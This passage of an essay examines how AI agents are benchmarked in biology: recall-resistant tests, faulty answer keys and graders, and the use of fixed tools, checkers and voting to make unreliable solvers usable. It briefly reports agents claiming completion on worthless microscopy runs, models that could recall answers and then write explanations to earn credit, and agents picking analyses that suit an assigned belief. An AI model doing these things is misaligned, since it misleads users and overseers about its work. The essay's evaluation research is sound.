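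Newer results are mixed. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* found that AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 put 92% to 94% of the molecules in the right area, compared with 83% for a conventional physics-based program. All the molecules bind to one enzyme, so a model that always chose the same area would pass this check. But the most common error in the detailed positions was about one ångström, less than the length of a typical chemical bond, and the models were also accurate on molecules unlike those in their training data.

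Boltz-2 also responds to mutations to some extent. In *BoltzOmics*, its predictions of how strongly drugs bind correlated with experiments at about 0.75 for normal proteins and 0.48 to 0.60 for mutated ones. It still beat all five other methods tested on the mutated proteins.

A model can also place a drug correctly inside a protein pocket whose shape it gets wrong. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* describes this for the protein LRRK2, whose pocket has a feature first seen in a 2025 structure. Boltz-2 and RoseTTAFold3 placed the drug within 1.3 ångströms of its true position but gave the pocket the shape known from earlier structures. A benchmark that checked only the drug's position would count both predictions as successes.

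### Tests built to resist recall

Benchmark designers can also make recall harder from the start. In CompBioBench, described in *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology*, some tasks contain synthetic data or real data with an added signal. In others, the designers remove or scramble the metadata, the labels and descriptions that come with a dataset.

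Removing a label such as "liver, patient 12" stops an agent from reading the answer, but the thousands of gene-activity values that remain can identify the dataset almost uniquely. CompBioBench lets agents use outside databases, where the original may be available with its labels intact. Scrambling the labels protects against this only if the correct answer depends on the new arrangement. Adding a signal to the data is a stronger defence, because the published study doesn't contain what the designers added later.

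In *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) go further and simulate all of their data. They built 129 problems in genomics and related fields for OpenAI. They avoided well-known textbook cases, and the agents had no internet access. Only ten problems are public; another 50 went to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and OpenAI kept the remaining 69 private.

One problem asks for the risk that a couple will conceive a child with an inherited disease after one partner has tested negative. The disease gene, DRX1, is invented, so a model can't recall its carrier rate. The data contain several traps. For instance, only some of the possible partners have been tested, and they aren't typical of the full list, so an agent that uses only the tested partners calculates the wrong risk.

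Li and Ho checked for shortcuts by running plausible but wrong analyses like this one and confirming that the resulting answers fell clearly outside the accepted range. They also had leading models attempt draft problems, then read the records for leaked information and unintended routes to the answer. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems.

These checks can catch only the shortcuts that someone thought of or that a trial model used. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) says that GPT models helped to test and harden the problems, so a shortcut that only another company's model would find could have survived. Simulated data may also have regularities that real data lack, and a model could learn them from the public problems. Li and Ho acknowledge that their data don't reproduce the scale, oddities and gaps in documentation of real studies.

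Another drawback of simulation is that knowing a lot about real genes helps a model little when the gene is invented. GeneBench-Pro is therefore good evidence about statistical reasoning, but it can't settle whether Claude's use of remembered biology in BioMysteryBench was expertise. Unpublished experiments on real genes would test that better. Problems that nobody has solved, such as the open mathematics problems that GPT-6 Astra sometimes solves, are also better tests because there is no published solution to recall.

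### Grading the work as well as the answer

Another approach is to examine how the model reached its answer. Pham and Hy (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, reviewed 109 systems and 28 benchmarks or other evaluation resources. They argue that testers should judge the whole workflow, including the choice of data, the tools and settings, the intermediate files and the evidence for each claim. They rank the support for a result in five stages:

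1. The system produces an example output.
2. It demonstrably runs the analysis.
3. Its records are complete enough for someone else to rerun the analysis.
4. Someone evaluates the analysis scientifically.
5. A new experiment tests the result.

A correct benchmark answer doesn't guarantee even the third stage. Pham and Hy found that planning and tool use had advanced faster than the ability to rerun and check the work.

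Process grading can catch a lucky guess or a wrong input file. SciARP, the test with faults planted partway through a problem, already required a valid method as well as the right answer. Process grading can also show where an analysis went wrong. In one GeneBench-Pro problem, the agent must estimate the amount of a protein from six of its fragments. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both threw out the same four faulty calibration runs. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments, while GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that two disagreed with the rest and left them out. Scoring only the final answers would show one failure and one success, but not that most of the work was the same.

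But that comparison relies on the models' own summaries of their reasoning, which may not show how they reached their answers. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a study of orthopaedic exam questions, notes that language models can invent references and give plausible but incorrect explanations. GeneBench-Pro's prompt tells the agent that the quality of its reasoning counts towards its grade, but the scoring checks only the answer. Even if graders did score the explanation, a model could recall the answer and then earn credit by writing a good explanation for it.

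Logs of commands and files are harder to fake than an explanation, but they are also incomplete. In the twelve-sample problem, an agent might recognise the study, run a standard analysis, and then pick the genes it remembers from a long list of candidates. Every command in the log would look reasonable. A tester could rerun the saved code and see where the chosen genes rank. If they come first by a wide margin, the data support the answer, however the agent arrived at it. If they rank fortieth and the log contains no reason for choosing them, the answer probably came from something outside the analysis.

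Strict process grading can also penalise real expertise. A model that correctly recognises a viral sequence on sight has no steps to show, so a grader who expects a database search might mark it down. The tester could instead ask the model to confirm the match with a search, then swap in a sequence from a related virus and see whether the answer changes.

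## Faulty questions and graders that produce apparent brittleness

A solve count depends on the test as well as the model. A wrong answer key, an unclear question or an error-prone grader can make a reliable model look brittle, and can also cause wrong answers to be marked correct.

### What each fault does to a solve count

Suppose the answer key for the twelve-sample problem names a wrong gene because someone copied the wrong line from a lab record. A model that correctly identifies both genes every time scores 0 out of 5. If it mistakenly names the gene in the key on one attempt, it scores 1 out of 5 because the grader marks that wrong answer correct.

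When a question is ambiguous, a model's answers tend to be marked correct on some attempts and wrong on others. *BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from the bioinformatics benchmark BixBench that compares gene activity in patients and controls. The analysis behind the answer key adjusts for each person's sex, but the question doesn't mention this. Adjusting and not adjusting are both defensible, and they can lead to different answers. A model that adjusts for sex on two attempts out of five could get a brittle win even if all five analyses were sound.

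Graders also make errors. Vals AI, for example, uses a language model to decide whether each BioMysteryBench answer matches the key. If a grader accepted 5% of wrong answers at random, a model that never really solves a problem would still have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of at least one false win in five attempts. Among 18 such problems, about four would have false wins, almost all of them brittle.

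Those numbers closely match the results of Claude Opus 4.6. It solved five of the 23 human-difficult problems at least three times each, and had brittle wins on four of the other 18. The hypothetical grader could have produced all four. The same grader would have little effect on problems that the model can solve. Even if it also rejected 5% of right answers, a model that was right on all five attempts would still have a 98% chance of a reliable win. Random grading errors could therefore create the contrast that Mythos Preview found between the two sets.

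There is no evidence that this happened. An error rate of 5% seems high for answers as short as the name of a gene, though Anthropic's post doesn't give a rate for its grader. To find out, someone would have to read the four to eight answers that earned those points, because solve counts alone aren't enough.

Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, gives some reassurance that BioMysteryBench is easy to grade. He scored Gemini 3.8 Flash on 60 of the problems with fixed rules instead of a language model, after leaving out three problems whose answers are large tables. Fixing two bugs he found in his answer keys and answer-reading code changed the gap between his two main conditions by the equivalent of one attempt in 180, and stricter rules changed no scores.

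In his runs, he stopped each attempt after 35 minutes or 600,000 tokens. In the first run with a minimal prompt, the model solved 36 of the 60 problems, and 19 of its 24 failures came from hitting a limit. A tight limit is reasonable if the tester cares about speed or cost, but it can make a sound method look brittle.

### The nine problems that Anthropic removed

By July 2026, Anthropic had removed six of the 23 human-difficult problems and three of the 76 human-solvable ones, "based on external feedback". Its system card for Claude Opus 5 doesn't explain what was wrong with them or name the people who reported them.

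Anthropic has removed 37% of the problems that no expert solved (ten of 27), but only 4% of those that an expert solved. These figures include the four malformed questions it threw out before release.

A difference like this is expected because sorting questions by whether experts can solve them concentrates the faulty ones in the unsolved group. For example, a set of 100 questions might include ten with wrong answer keys. If a panel of experts solves 72 of the 90 sound questions (80%) and never matches a wrong key, 28 questions go unsolved, including all ten faulty ones. Faulty questions then make up more than a third of the "difficult" set, compared with a tenth of the full set.

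Part of the difference may also come from outside users examining the difficult problems more closely, possibly leaving more faults in the solvable set. An expert's success doesn't prove that a question is sound either, since the expert may have read an ambiguous question the same way its author did.

Scores from before and after the removals are hard to compare. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives that model's scores on the original problems, and the later Opus 5 card gives Opus 4.8's scores on the reduced set. The last column shows the highest score that the removals alone could have produced, assuming Opus 4.8 had failed every removed problem on every attempt.

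| Claude Opus 4.8 | Original problems | Reduced set | Most that removal alone could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-solvable | 80.4% | 88.5% | 83.7% |
| Human-difficult | 40.0% | 42.4% | 54.1% |

The score on the solvable problems rose by more than the removals can explain, so something else must have changed too. It may have been the model's settings, since Anthropic ran the earlier test without extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers.

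The difficult problems are more informative. A score of 40.0% on 23 problems equals an average of 9.2 solved problems, and 42.4% on 17 equals 7.2. If the six removed problems account for the difference of 2.0, Opus 4.8 succeeded on about a third of its attempts at them. The true share was higher if the later settings also helped on the difficult set. This is a rough estimate because both scores contain random variation. Still, it makes it unlikely that all six problems had wrong keys or lacked the necessary data, since a model would almost never solve such problems. Ambiguous wording or easily guessed answers would explain the estimate better.

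Some of the early successes on the difficult set therefore probably came from problems that Anthropic no longer considers fit for use. Anthropic hasn't published solve counts for these six problems, so it is unknown whether those successes were brittle wins. If Anthropic had picked the six at random, there would be a 73% chance that they included at least one of Opus 4.6's four brittle wins.

At least one outside tester besides Vals AI has probably moved to the reduced set. *POSEIDON* (2026), a project that builds training tasks for scientific agents, also reports results on 90 BioMysteryBench problems.

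### Audits of other benchmarks

The company Phylo published a subset of 50 of BixBench's 205 questions after domain experts had re-reviewed them and revised 17. Tu and colleagues, several of whom work at Phylo, broke these revisions down into 24 faults. In 21 cases the question was unclear or left out something necessary. The other three were errors in the reference analysis, which in one case treated the gene FAM138A as protein-coding when it isn't.

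The experts changed only the wording of 13 of the 17 questions, and both the wording and the answer of the other four. Wrong answer keys were thus much rarer than unclear questions, which are the ones likely to produce false brittle wins.

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, reached a similar conclusion when they annotated BixBench by hand. One question asks for genes that change "across all comparisons", which could mean in every comparison or in at least one. In some other tasks, the answer in the key wasn't the top result when they reran the analysis. They recommend accepting several answers or a range of values for some questions, instead of dividing all answers into right and wrong.

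BioMysteryBench should have fewer faults of this kind, because its correct answers don't depend on the method of analysis. But a question can still be badly worded, or the effect can be too weak to detect in the data provided.

Expert review is slow, so Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard to automate part of it. BenchGuard gives a language model the question, the reference solution, the grading script and a description of the computing environment, and prompts it to find contradictions between them. For instance, the reference solution might leave some genes out of the analysis even though the question covers all of them.

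Five models used BenchGuard on the 50 BixBench questions, at a total cost of under $15. At least one of them exactly identified 20 of the 24 faults the experts found (83.3%), a generous measure much like pass@5. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 faults (54.2%), and three or more models agreed on only 11.

The five models also produced many false alarms or near misses. They made 383 reports about the 50 questions, many of them duplicates. Depending on the model, 23% to 47% of the reports on the 17 revised questions exactly matched a fault on the experts' list. But that list is incomplete. All five models correctly reported that one reference program silently drops two samples, which the experts had not flagged.

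BenchGuard also found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. Nine subject experts had already helped review those tasks. Seven of the faults were in the instructions, four in the reference solutions and one in the grading. One task pointed to the wrong input file, and another couldn't be done as written. The count doesn't show how many faults the audit missed.

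The best-known audit concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a large benchmark of very hard academic questions. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, examined the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that 29% (± 3.7 points) had answers that conflicted directly with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

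FutureHouse blamed the benchmark's incentives, which rewarded people for writing questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong answer key easily meets that criterion, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. BioMysteryBench's difficult set has the same selection effect, but there it comes from choosing questions that experts, rather than models, failed.

A conflict with one published paper doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, as the changing findings on metformin show. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, later did its own check and reported a lower error rate of 18%, which is still enough to matter when models differ by a few points. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, and in 2026 another team published HLE-Verified, a checked and revised version of the exam.

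### Finding suspicious questions from models' results

A large benchmark may have thousands of questions, too many for experts to check them all. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Stanford, uses models' results to decide which ones they should check first. The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then calculates several statistics for each question. One is the correlation between success on that question and the total score, which can be written as

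r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))

where M₁ is the average total score of the models that got the question right, M₀ is the average for those that got it wrong, s is the standard deviation of the total scores, and q is the share of models that got it right. Better models usually do better on each question, so r should be positive. If it is negative, the weaker models are getting the question right and the stronger ones are getting it wrong, which is what a wrong answer key might cause.

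Stanford AI Lab reports that experts examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and in the best case 84% of them were invalid. The lab also looked at the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and found about 30 invalid. One was ambiguous, one had a wrong key, and the other 28 had grading problems. A grader might accept "4" but reject "$4.00". A model that always writes the dollar sign would score 0 out of 5 on such a question, and one that writes it on three of five attempts would score 2 out of 5, which is a brittle win. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second afterwards.

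The method assumes that a single underlying ability explains how well models do and that the average score summarises it. A valid question can break this assumption. Suppose a model trained mainly on viral genomes has a mediocre total score but is the only one to recognise a rare virus. Then M₁ is below M₀, r is negative, and the method flags a valid question. If a curator deleted every flagged question without checking it, the benchmark would lose some of the problems that reveal unusual skills. The Stanford team avoids this by sending flagged questions to experts, so a false alarm wastes only the experts' time.

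Chance also produces false alarms when there are few models. Vals AI's BioMysteryBench table lists 30 models. With a sample of that size, a valid question whose true correlation is 0.1 would have a negative measured correlation nearly 30% of the time.

The method also can't flag a question that every model fails, because r is undefined when there are no successful models to compare with the rest. A wrong answer key on a very hard problem could therefore easily go unnoticed, and such problems are most likely to be in the human-difficult set.

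### How to tell a faulty question from an unreliable model

Suppose a model solves the twelve-sample problem once in five attempts. The grader is the easiest thing to check first. The tester can save the five answers and grade each one 20 times. If the same answer gets different verdicts, some of the variation in the solve count comes from the grader.

A grader can also make the same mistake every time, which regrading won't reveal. To find such mistakes, the tester can submit the correct genes under their official symbols, older names and database identifiers, and then submit answers known to be wrong. If the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, the tester needs to submit 59 wrong answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one false acceptance.

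Another check is to run the reference solution through the grader. *POSEIDON* did this for the coding benchmark BioCoder. It excluded three problems whose reference solutions wouldn't run and confirmed that the solutions to the remaining 154 passed. This catches broken code and mismatched formats, but it can't catch a wrong answer key if the reference solution contains the same error.

The tester should next compare the answers of several models, preferably from different companies. If the models keep giving the same two genes and the key lists another pair, the tester should check the key against the original lab record. The models could still all be wrong, for example because they chose the genes whose activity fell the most. If the answers fall into two groups, the question may have two reasonable readings. If the wrong answers are all different, the models are probably guessing, or the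 data may not contain enough information.

The tester should then read the failed attempts. A wrong input file or a faulty calculation suggests that the model is at fault, while a sound analysis that differs from the reference only in a choice the question left open suggests a problem with the wording. The tester can then clarify that choice in the question, without giving any other hint, and run the model again. If it succeeds five times out of five, the wording was probably the problem, because a model with a true solve rate of 40% would do that by luck only 1% of the time.

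The successful attempt needs as much scrutiny as the failures. A tester who reads only the failures will find the faults that lowered the model's score but miss any that raised it, so every correction will increase the score.

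## How checking, voting and fixed tools make an unreliable solver usable

If the question and the grader are sound, a low solve count means that the model's own runs varied. A user can still get dependable answers by giving the fragile steps to fixed software, or by running the model several times and then checking the answers, taking a vote, or rejecting answers that look doubtful. Each method addresses only some causes of variation.

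### Why runs differ

Because models choose words partly at random, two runs of an agent are almost never identical, but many of the differences are harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of agents that call software tools. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order but gave them different inputs. They were right 90.2% of the time when the order was stable and 61.2% when it wasn't. Differences in the inputs had no clear link to success.

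An early difference between runs can do more harm than a later one, because later steps build on it. An agent that opens the wrong article at step two may reason correctly from then on and still give a wrong answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 general-knowledge questions that took several searches to answer. Runs of the same question first diverged at the second step in about half of cases with Llama 3.1 70B, but in only 4% to 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

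Results can also vary because of the databases a model queries. In *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026) sent the same 120 queries to NCBI, the US government's public collection of genetic data, every hour for a day. They used NCBI's own programs and no language model, yet the share of successful queries rose and fell from one round to the next.

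Runs sometimes differ because the question leaves room for different analyses. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave each AI agent one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and collected about 5,000 analyses. Another AI rejected one third of them as invalid. On a question about television news and political views, some of the remaining analyses found a positive effect and others a negative one. Much of the spread came from ordinary choices, such as which other variables to adjust for, but some arose because certain agents were prompted to look for support for the hypothesis.

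An agent's expectations can influence those choices. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, asked agents whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. The instructions described some agents as believers in the link and others as sceptics. The believers reported larger effects from the same data. Across this and three other topics, an AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 reports, and panels of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40.

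On questions like these, runs can disagree even when none contains a mistake, and forcing them to agree with software would only hide the uncertainty. BioMysteryBench mostly avoids this problem because its answers are controlled. If two runs name different genes, they can't both be right, even if both analyses look sensible.

### Replacing fragile steps with a fixed tool

The clearest case of finding a cause and removing it comes from virology. Many virology projects begin by collecting every sequence record that meets certain conditions, such as host, country, collection date and minimum length. Nasri and colleagues wrote VirBench, a set of 120 queries for such records, covering 40 pathogens. They found the correct number of records for each query by running it by hand on the NCBI Virus website. Six agents then tried each query three times, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched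 this number exactly.

A virologist can set all the conditions on the website with a few clicks, but NCBI's interfaces for programs support only some of them. An agent has to combine several interfaces, download records in batches of up to 1,000, and apply the missing conditions itself. It may stop partway through the download or apply a condition wrongly. The information can also be in an unexpected field. One query asked for certain influenza sequences from Korea, but the three matching records had an empty location field and included "Korea" only in the name of the virus.

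The researchers built a program, gget virus, that does this work the same way every time. It fetches short descriptions of the records, applies the conditions that NCBI supports, checks the others itself, and downloads full records only for the matches. The program retries if the server fails, and if the server rejects a condition, it applies that condition after the download. The researchers then repeated the test, telling the agents to use the program.

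| Agent | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Most of the variation between runs disappeared as well. The team measured it for each query as

stability = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

where μ is the average of the three counts that an agent returned and σ is their standard deviation. Three identical counts score 1. With the tool, every agent averaged between 0.92 and 1.00.

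GPT-5.5 averaged 1.00 even without the tool, although it got 8.7% of answers wrong. So when it was wrong, it mostly returned the same or nearly the same number each time. Running it again would have revealed few of these errors, but giving it a better tool removed almost all of them.

The exception was one query that GPT-5.5 solved on one of three attempts. On that attempt, it found and used gget virus without being told to. The win was brittle because it depended on the model happening to pick the right tool.

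A fixed tool helps because it leaves the model fewer chances to go wrong. A model that must make ten independent decisions, each with a 90% chance of being right, gets all ten right 35% of the time. If a program makes eight of them correctly, that rises to 81%. Most of the remaining errors in VirBench likewise came from the steps left to the agents. Some agents filtered the program's correct output a second time and introduced errors. In 25 runs, GPT-5.2-pro did not use the program at all, although it was told to.

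The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. The researchers took the correct answers from the NCBI website and designed gget virus to match that website's behaviour, so the tool had an advantage on conventions such as looking for a country in a virus's name. They also scored only the number of records, and an agent could report the right number after finding the wrong records. The Claude and GPT agents had a limit of 120 seconds for each piece of code, which may have cut off some of the slow downloads that the tool avoids. The team also reran or left out runs that failed outright. For GPT-5.5 without the tool, 16 of the 360 runs are missing from the results, and counting them as failures would lower its accuracy to about 87%. None of this could explain a rise from 17% to 93%, but it could affect the differences of a few points between the best agents.

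A small error in the data can change a scientific conclusion. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) describes a query for Ebola sequences collected from people in Africa in the first half of 2014, early in the West African epidemic. The correct answer was 266 sequences. Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106 on one run, 15 on another and 5 on a third.

Luebbert's team used each set to build a family tree of the virus and estimate when the sampled viruses last shared an ancestor, which indicates when the outbreak began. The full set gave January 2014. The 106 sequences gave April 2014 because they included none from Guinea. One of the two smaller sets gave 1922. A researcher would probably question 1922, but April 2014 looks believable. The team also looked for mutations in the parts of the virus that two antibody treatments attach to, and the three runs gave different results for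 how much those parts vary.

The example shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does with current models. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025 and was the weakest of the six agents. Luebbert attributes the choice of Sonnet 4 to biosafety restrictions that ruled out Anthropic's newer models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the team did test Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 83.2%. Luebbert, whose post appears on Anthropic's website, expects that agents may soon need tools like gget virus much less. She argues that having an agent reinvent the same search every time would still be wasteful and hard to audit.

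### Checking the answers

If no one can remove the cause of the variation, a user can still run the model repeatedly and keep an answer that passes a check. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability 0.2 on each attempt, and the checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds (pass@k with k = 14) is 1 − 0.8^14, or 96%. On average, the user would need five attempts to get a right answer.

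Real checkers make mistakes. If a checker accepts all right answers but also a share f of the wrong ones, the proportion of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.2 and f = 0.05, that is 0.2 / 0.24, or 83%. With p = 0.02 and the same checker, it is only 29%, because the model now produces 49 wrong answers for every right one, and the 5% of wrong answers that the checker accepts outnumber the right ones. To get back to 83%, the checker could accept only about 0.4% of wrong answers. Extra attempts don't help, because each new accepted answer has the same chance of being wrong. The hardest problems, where successes are rarest, therefore need the most accurate checkers.

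The formula also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of which errors the model makes. A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers overall might always accept one particular error. If the model makes that error often, more of the accepted answers will be wrong than the formula predicts.

Mathematics has nearly perfect checkers. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, so one accepted proof is enough, however many attempts failed. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, but only once, and this is usually much easier than checking the proof.

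Biology rarely offers anything similar. Suppose nobody had recorded which genes the experimenters targeted in the twelve samples, and an agent named one. To confirm it, a laboratory might have to knock down that gene in fresh cells and see whether the same pattern of activity appears. If five attempts named five different genes, checking them would take up to five experiments. That could still be worthwhile, because testing five genes is far easier than testing 20,000.

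Partial checks take less work. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) presents teams' accounts of eight projects, mostly in the life sciences, in which AI agents wrote or repaired scientific software. The agents often expressed confidence in work with clear errors. The best safeguards were targets from outside the model, such as exactly matching an existing program's output or recovering the known answer from simulated data. These tests suit software because people can run a program on a case with a known answer before using it on a new one. They can show that an agent's gene-counting program works, but not that the agent then chose the right gene from the counts.

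How well an agent seems to have carried out an analysis can be a poor guide to how good the analysis is. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 16 tasks from published studies that measure things in microscope images, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria. Each agent tried each task three times, and its output files were scored from 0 to 1 against the original studies. For six agents running the same model, scores differed by more than 0.2 between identical runs in 40% of agent-task pairs.

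A language model also graded the quality of each analysis, from the choice of method to the final report. The grades had a correlation of 0.29 with the scores, which fell to 0.09 when the researchers left out runs that scored near zero. When a cell biologist reviewed 20 of the runs, the correlation was −0.03. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate link, but they provide no evidence that an expert reader could have picked out the accurate results. Where the three runs disagreed, the longest was the best in 20 of 70 cases, so choosing the longest run would have been about as good as choosing at random.

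Pan and colleagues' results also show how much a good checker could help. If a checker always picked the best of each agent's three runs, five of the six agents would score within 0.04 of one another, compared with a spread of 0.18 on their worst runs. The weaker agents could often do the work, but less dependably.

### Voting

Voting requires no checker. The user runs the model several times and takes the most common answer. Whether this helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Two problems with the same solve rate of 0.2 can illustrate this.

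On one problem, the wrong answers are all different, perhaps because the model is choosing among hundreds of weak candidates. The right answer therefore wins the vote if it appears at least twice. Voting over enough attempts makes a poor solver into a good one here, since the right answer wins 26% of the time with five attempts and 93% of the time with 20.

On the other problem, the model gives the right answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 30%. In the twelve-sample problem, the most common wrong answer might be the gene whose activity fell the most. Over 20 attempts, the right answer gets more votes than this wrong one only about 3% of the time, so the user would do better to pick a single answer at random. Seeing ten or so attempts agree would probably also make the user more confident in the wrong gene.

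Both problems would usually produce a brittle win or no win in BioMysteryBench. The solve count can't distinguish the two problems because it doesn't record what the wrong answers were.

The second pattern is common on hard multiple-choice questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Voting over 64 attempts per question lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of questions for one model and 66% for the other. These percentages include losses of any size, so a drop from a 3% chance to zero counts the same as a drop of 47 points. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. Voting did least harm on the biology questions, but there were only 19 of them.

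Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined why a model's repeated attempts at a question agree on a wrong answer. They used some batches of attempts to estimate how often the model chose each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes at those rates and compared the result with batches they had held back. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among attempts when the majority was wrong. For five other models, it reproduced nearly all of it. So these models mostly agree on a wrong answer because the question has a wrong answer that each attempt is likely to give, and additional attempts will tend to give it too.

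Voting helps only to the extent that the voters make different mistakes, so letting agents discuss their answers first can make the result worse. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), when agents disagreed at first, they all settled on the same wrong answer in 14.2% of cases after one round of discussion and in 23.9% after three.

Anthropic noticed that when Claude Opus 4.6 is unsure, it tends to try several methods and choose the answer they converge on. This amounts to a vote within a single attempt, so the same condition applies, and it works well if the methods fail in different ways. But if the gene whose activity fell the most isn't the one the experimenters targeted, three programs that count RNA fragments will probably still all rank it first. A method that compares the overall pattern of changes with earlier knockdown experiments could disagree with them, so its agreement would be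 stronger evidence. Anthropic's post doesn't report how often the answers that Opus 4.6 converged on were right.

Trying several methods can also make an analysis less trustworthy. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 statistical models and report one. Agents assigned to be believers or sceptics started with nearly identical results, but their results diverged as they chose what to try next, and they then tended to report one that suited their assigned belief. An agent that expects a certain gene could similarly try methods until one identifies it, and its report might look no different from a report in which all the methods agreed.

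### Declining to answer

A model that is right 60% of the time is much more useful if its confidence indicates which answers are right. Vals AI's finding of confident wrong answers on BioMysteryBench is discouraging, but it covers only failed attempts. A model's tone would still be somewhat informative if it sounded even more confident when it was right. Checking this would require reading the successful attempts in the same way.

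Pan and colleagues' microscopy tests point the same way. Some runs produced the required files but scored below 0.1, which means that the results were almost worthless. In 32 of 36 such runs, the model's closing message claimed that it had completed the task. (This total leaves out two agents whose software writes the closing summary.)

Agreement between runs is a better sign that an answer is right than the model's own confidence rating. Mehta asked three models to rate their confidence after each run and tested how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55, while the amount of variation between runs scored 0.65 to 0.74. The table compares voting with a stricter rule, which gives an answer only if three runs all agree.

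| Model | One run | Vote of three | When all three agree | Questions where all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting barely helped. Declining to answer some questions raised accuracy on the rest by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but it left about four questions in ten unanswered. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained almost nothing, so a user can't assume that declining will help a new model without testing it.

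These were general-knowledge questions, and agreement may be a weaker sign of correctness on expert ones. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family to GPQA Diamond and to AIME, a school mathematics competition. Higher agreement always went with higher accuracy, but the link was often weak. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Keeping only these high-agreement cases would have raised accuracy from 48% to 52%. The GPT-4.1 models are old, but a small check on three newer Claude models found the same kind of overconfidence.

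For every model and prompt that Ding tested, agreement was more informative on AIME than on GPQA Diamond. A likely reason is that AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can spread over many values, while GPQA Diamond offers only four options. If so, agreement should be more informative on a BioMysteryBench question that asks for a gene than on one that asks which organ some cells came from, though nobody appears to have tested this.

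Confidence can still be useful if the tester measures it inside the model instead of asking the model to state it. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) examined a model that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing text. The model answered 85% of 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions correctly. When the researchers withheld the 40% of answers with the lowest probabilities, accuracy on the rest rose to 97%. On a chemistry set, accuracy rose from 73% to 90%. Choosing among listed options is much simpler than a long analysis, so the method may not carry over to agents.

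In Bahuguna's results, one of the small models assigned slightly higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones across the whole of GPQA Diamond, but not among repeated attempts at the same question. This suggests that such probabilities could help a user decide which questions to trust the model on, but not choose among its five answers to a question.

*From Debate to Decision* tested a more elaborate rule, which works out a set of plausible answers and passes the case to a person if the set contains more than one. Across eight subjects, the rule caught 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers. In mathematics it caught only 11.4%, because the agents were so confident in their wrong answers that no alternative stayed in the set.

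The two voting problems from earlier show why no rule based on agreement is safe in general. Suppose a laboratory acts only when three runs agree. At a solve rate of 0.2, all three runs are right 0.8% of the time. If the wrong answers are scattered, the laboratory will almost never act, but when it does, the answer will nearly always be right. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer half the time, three runs will agree on it 12.5% of the time, and about 94% of the unanimous answers will be wrong.

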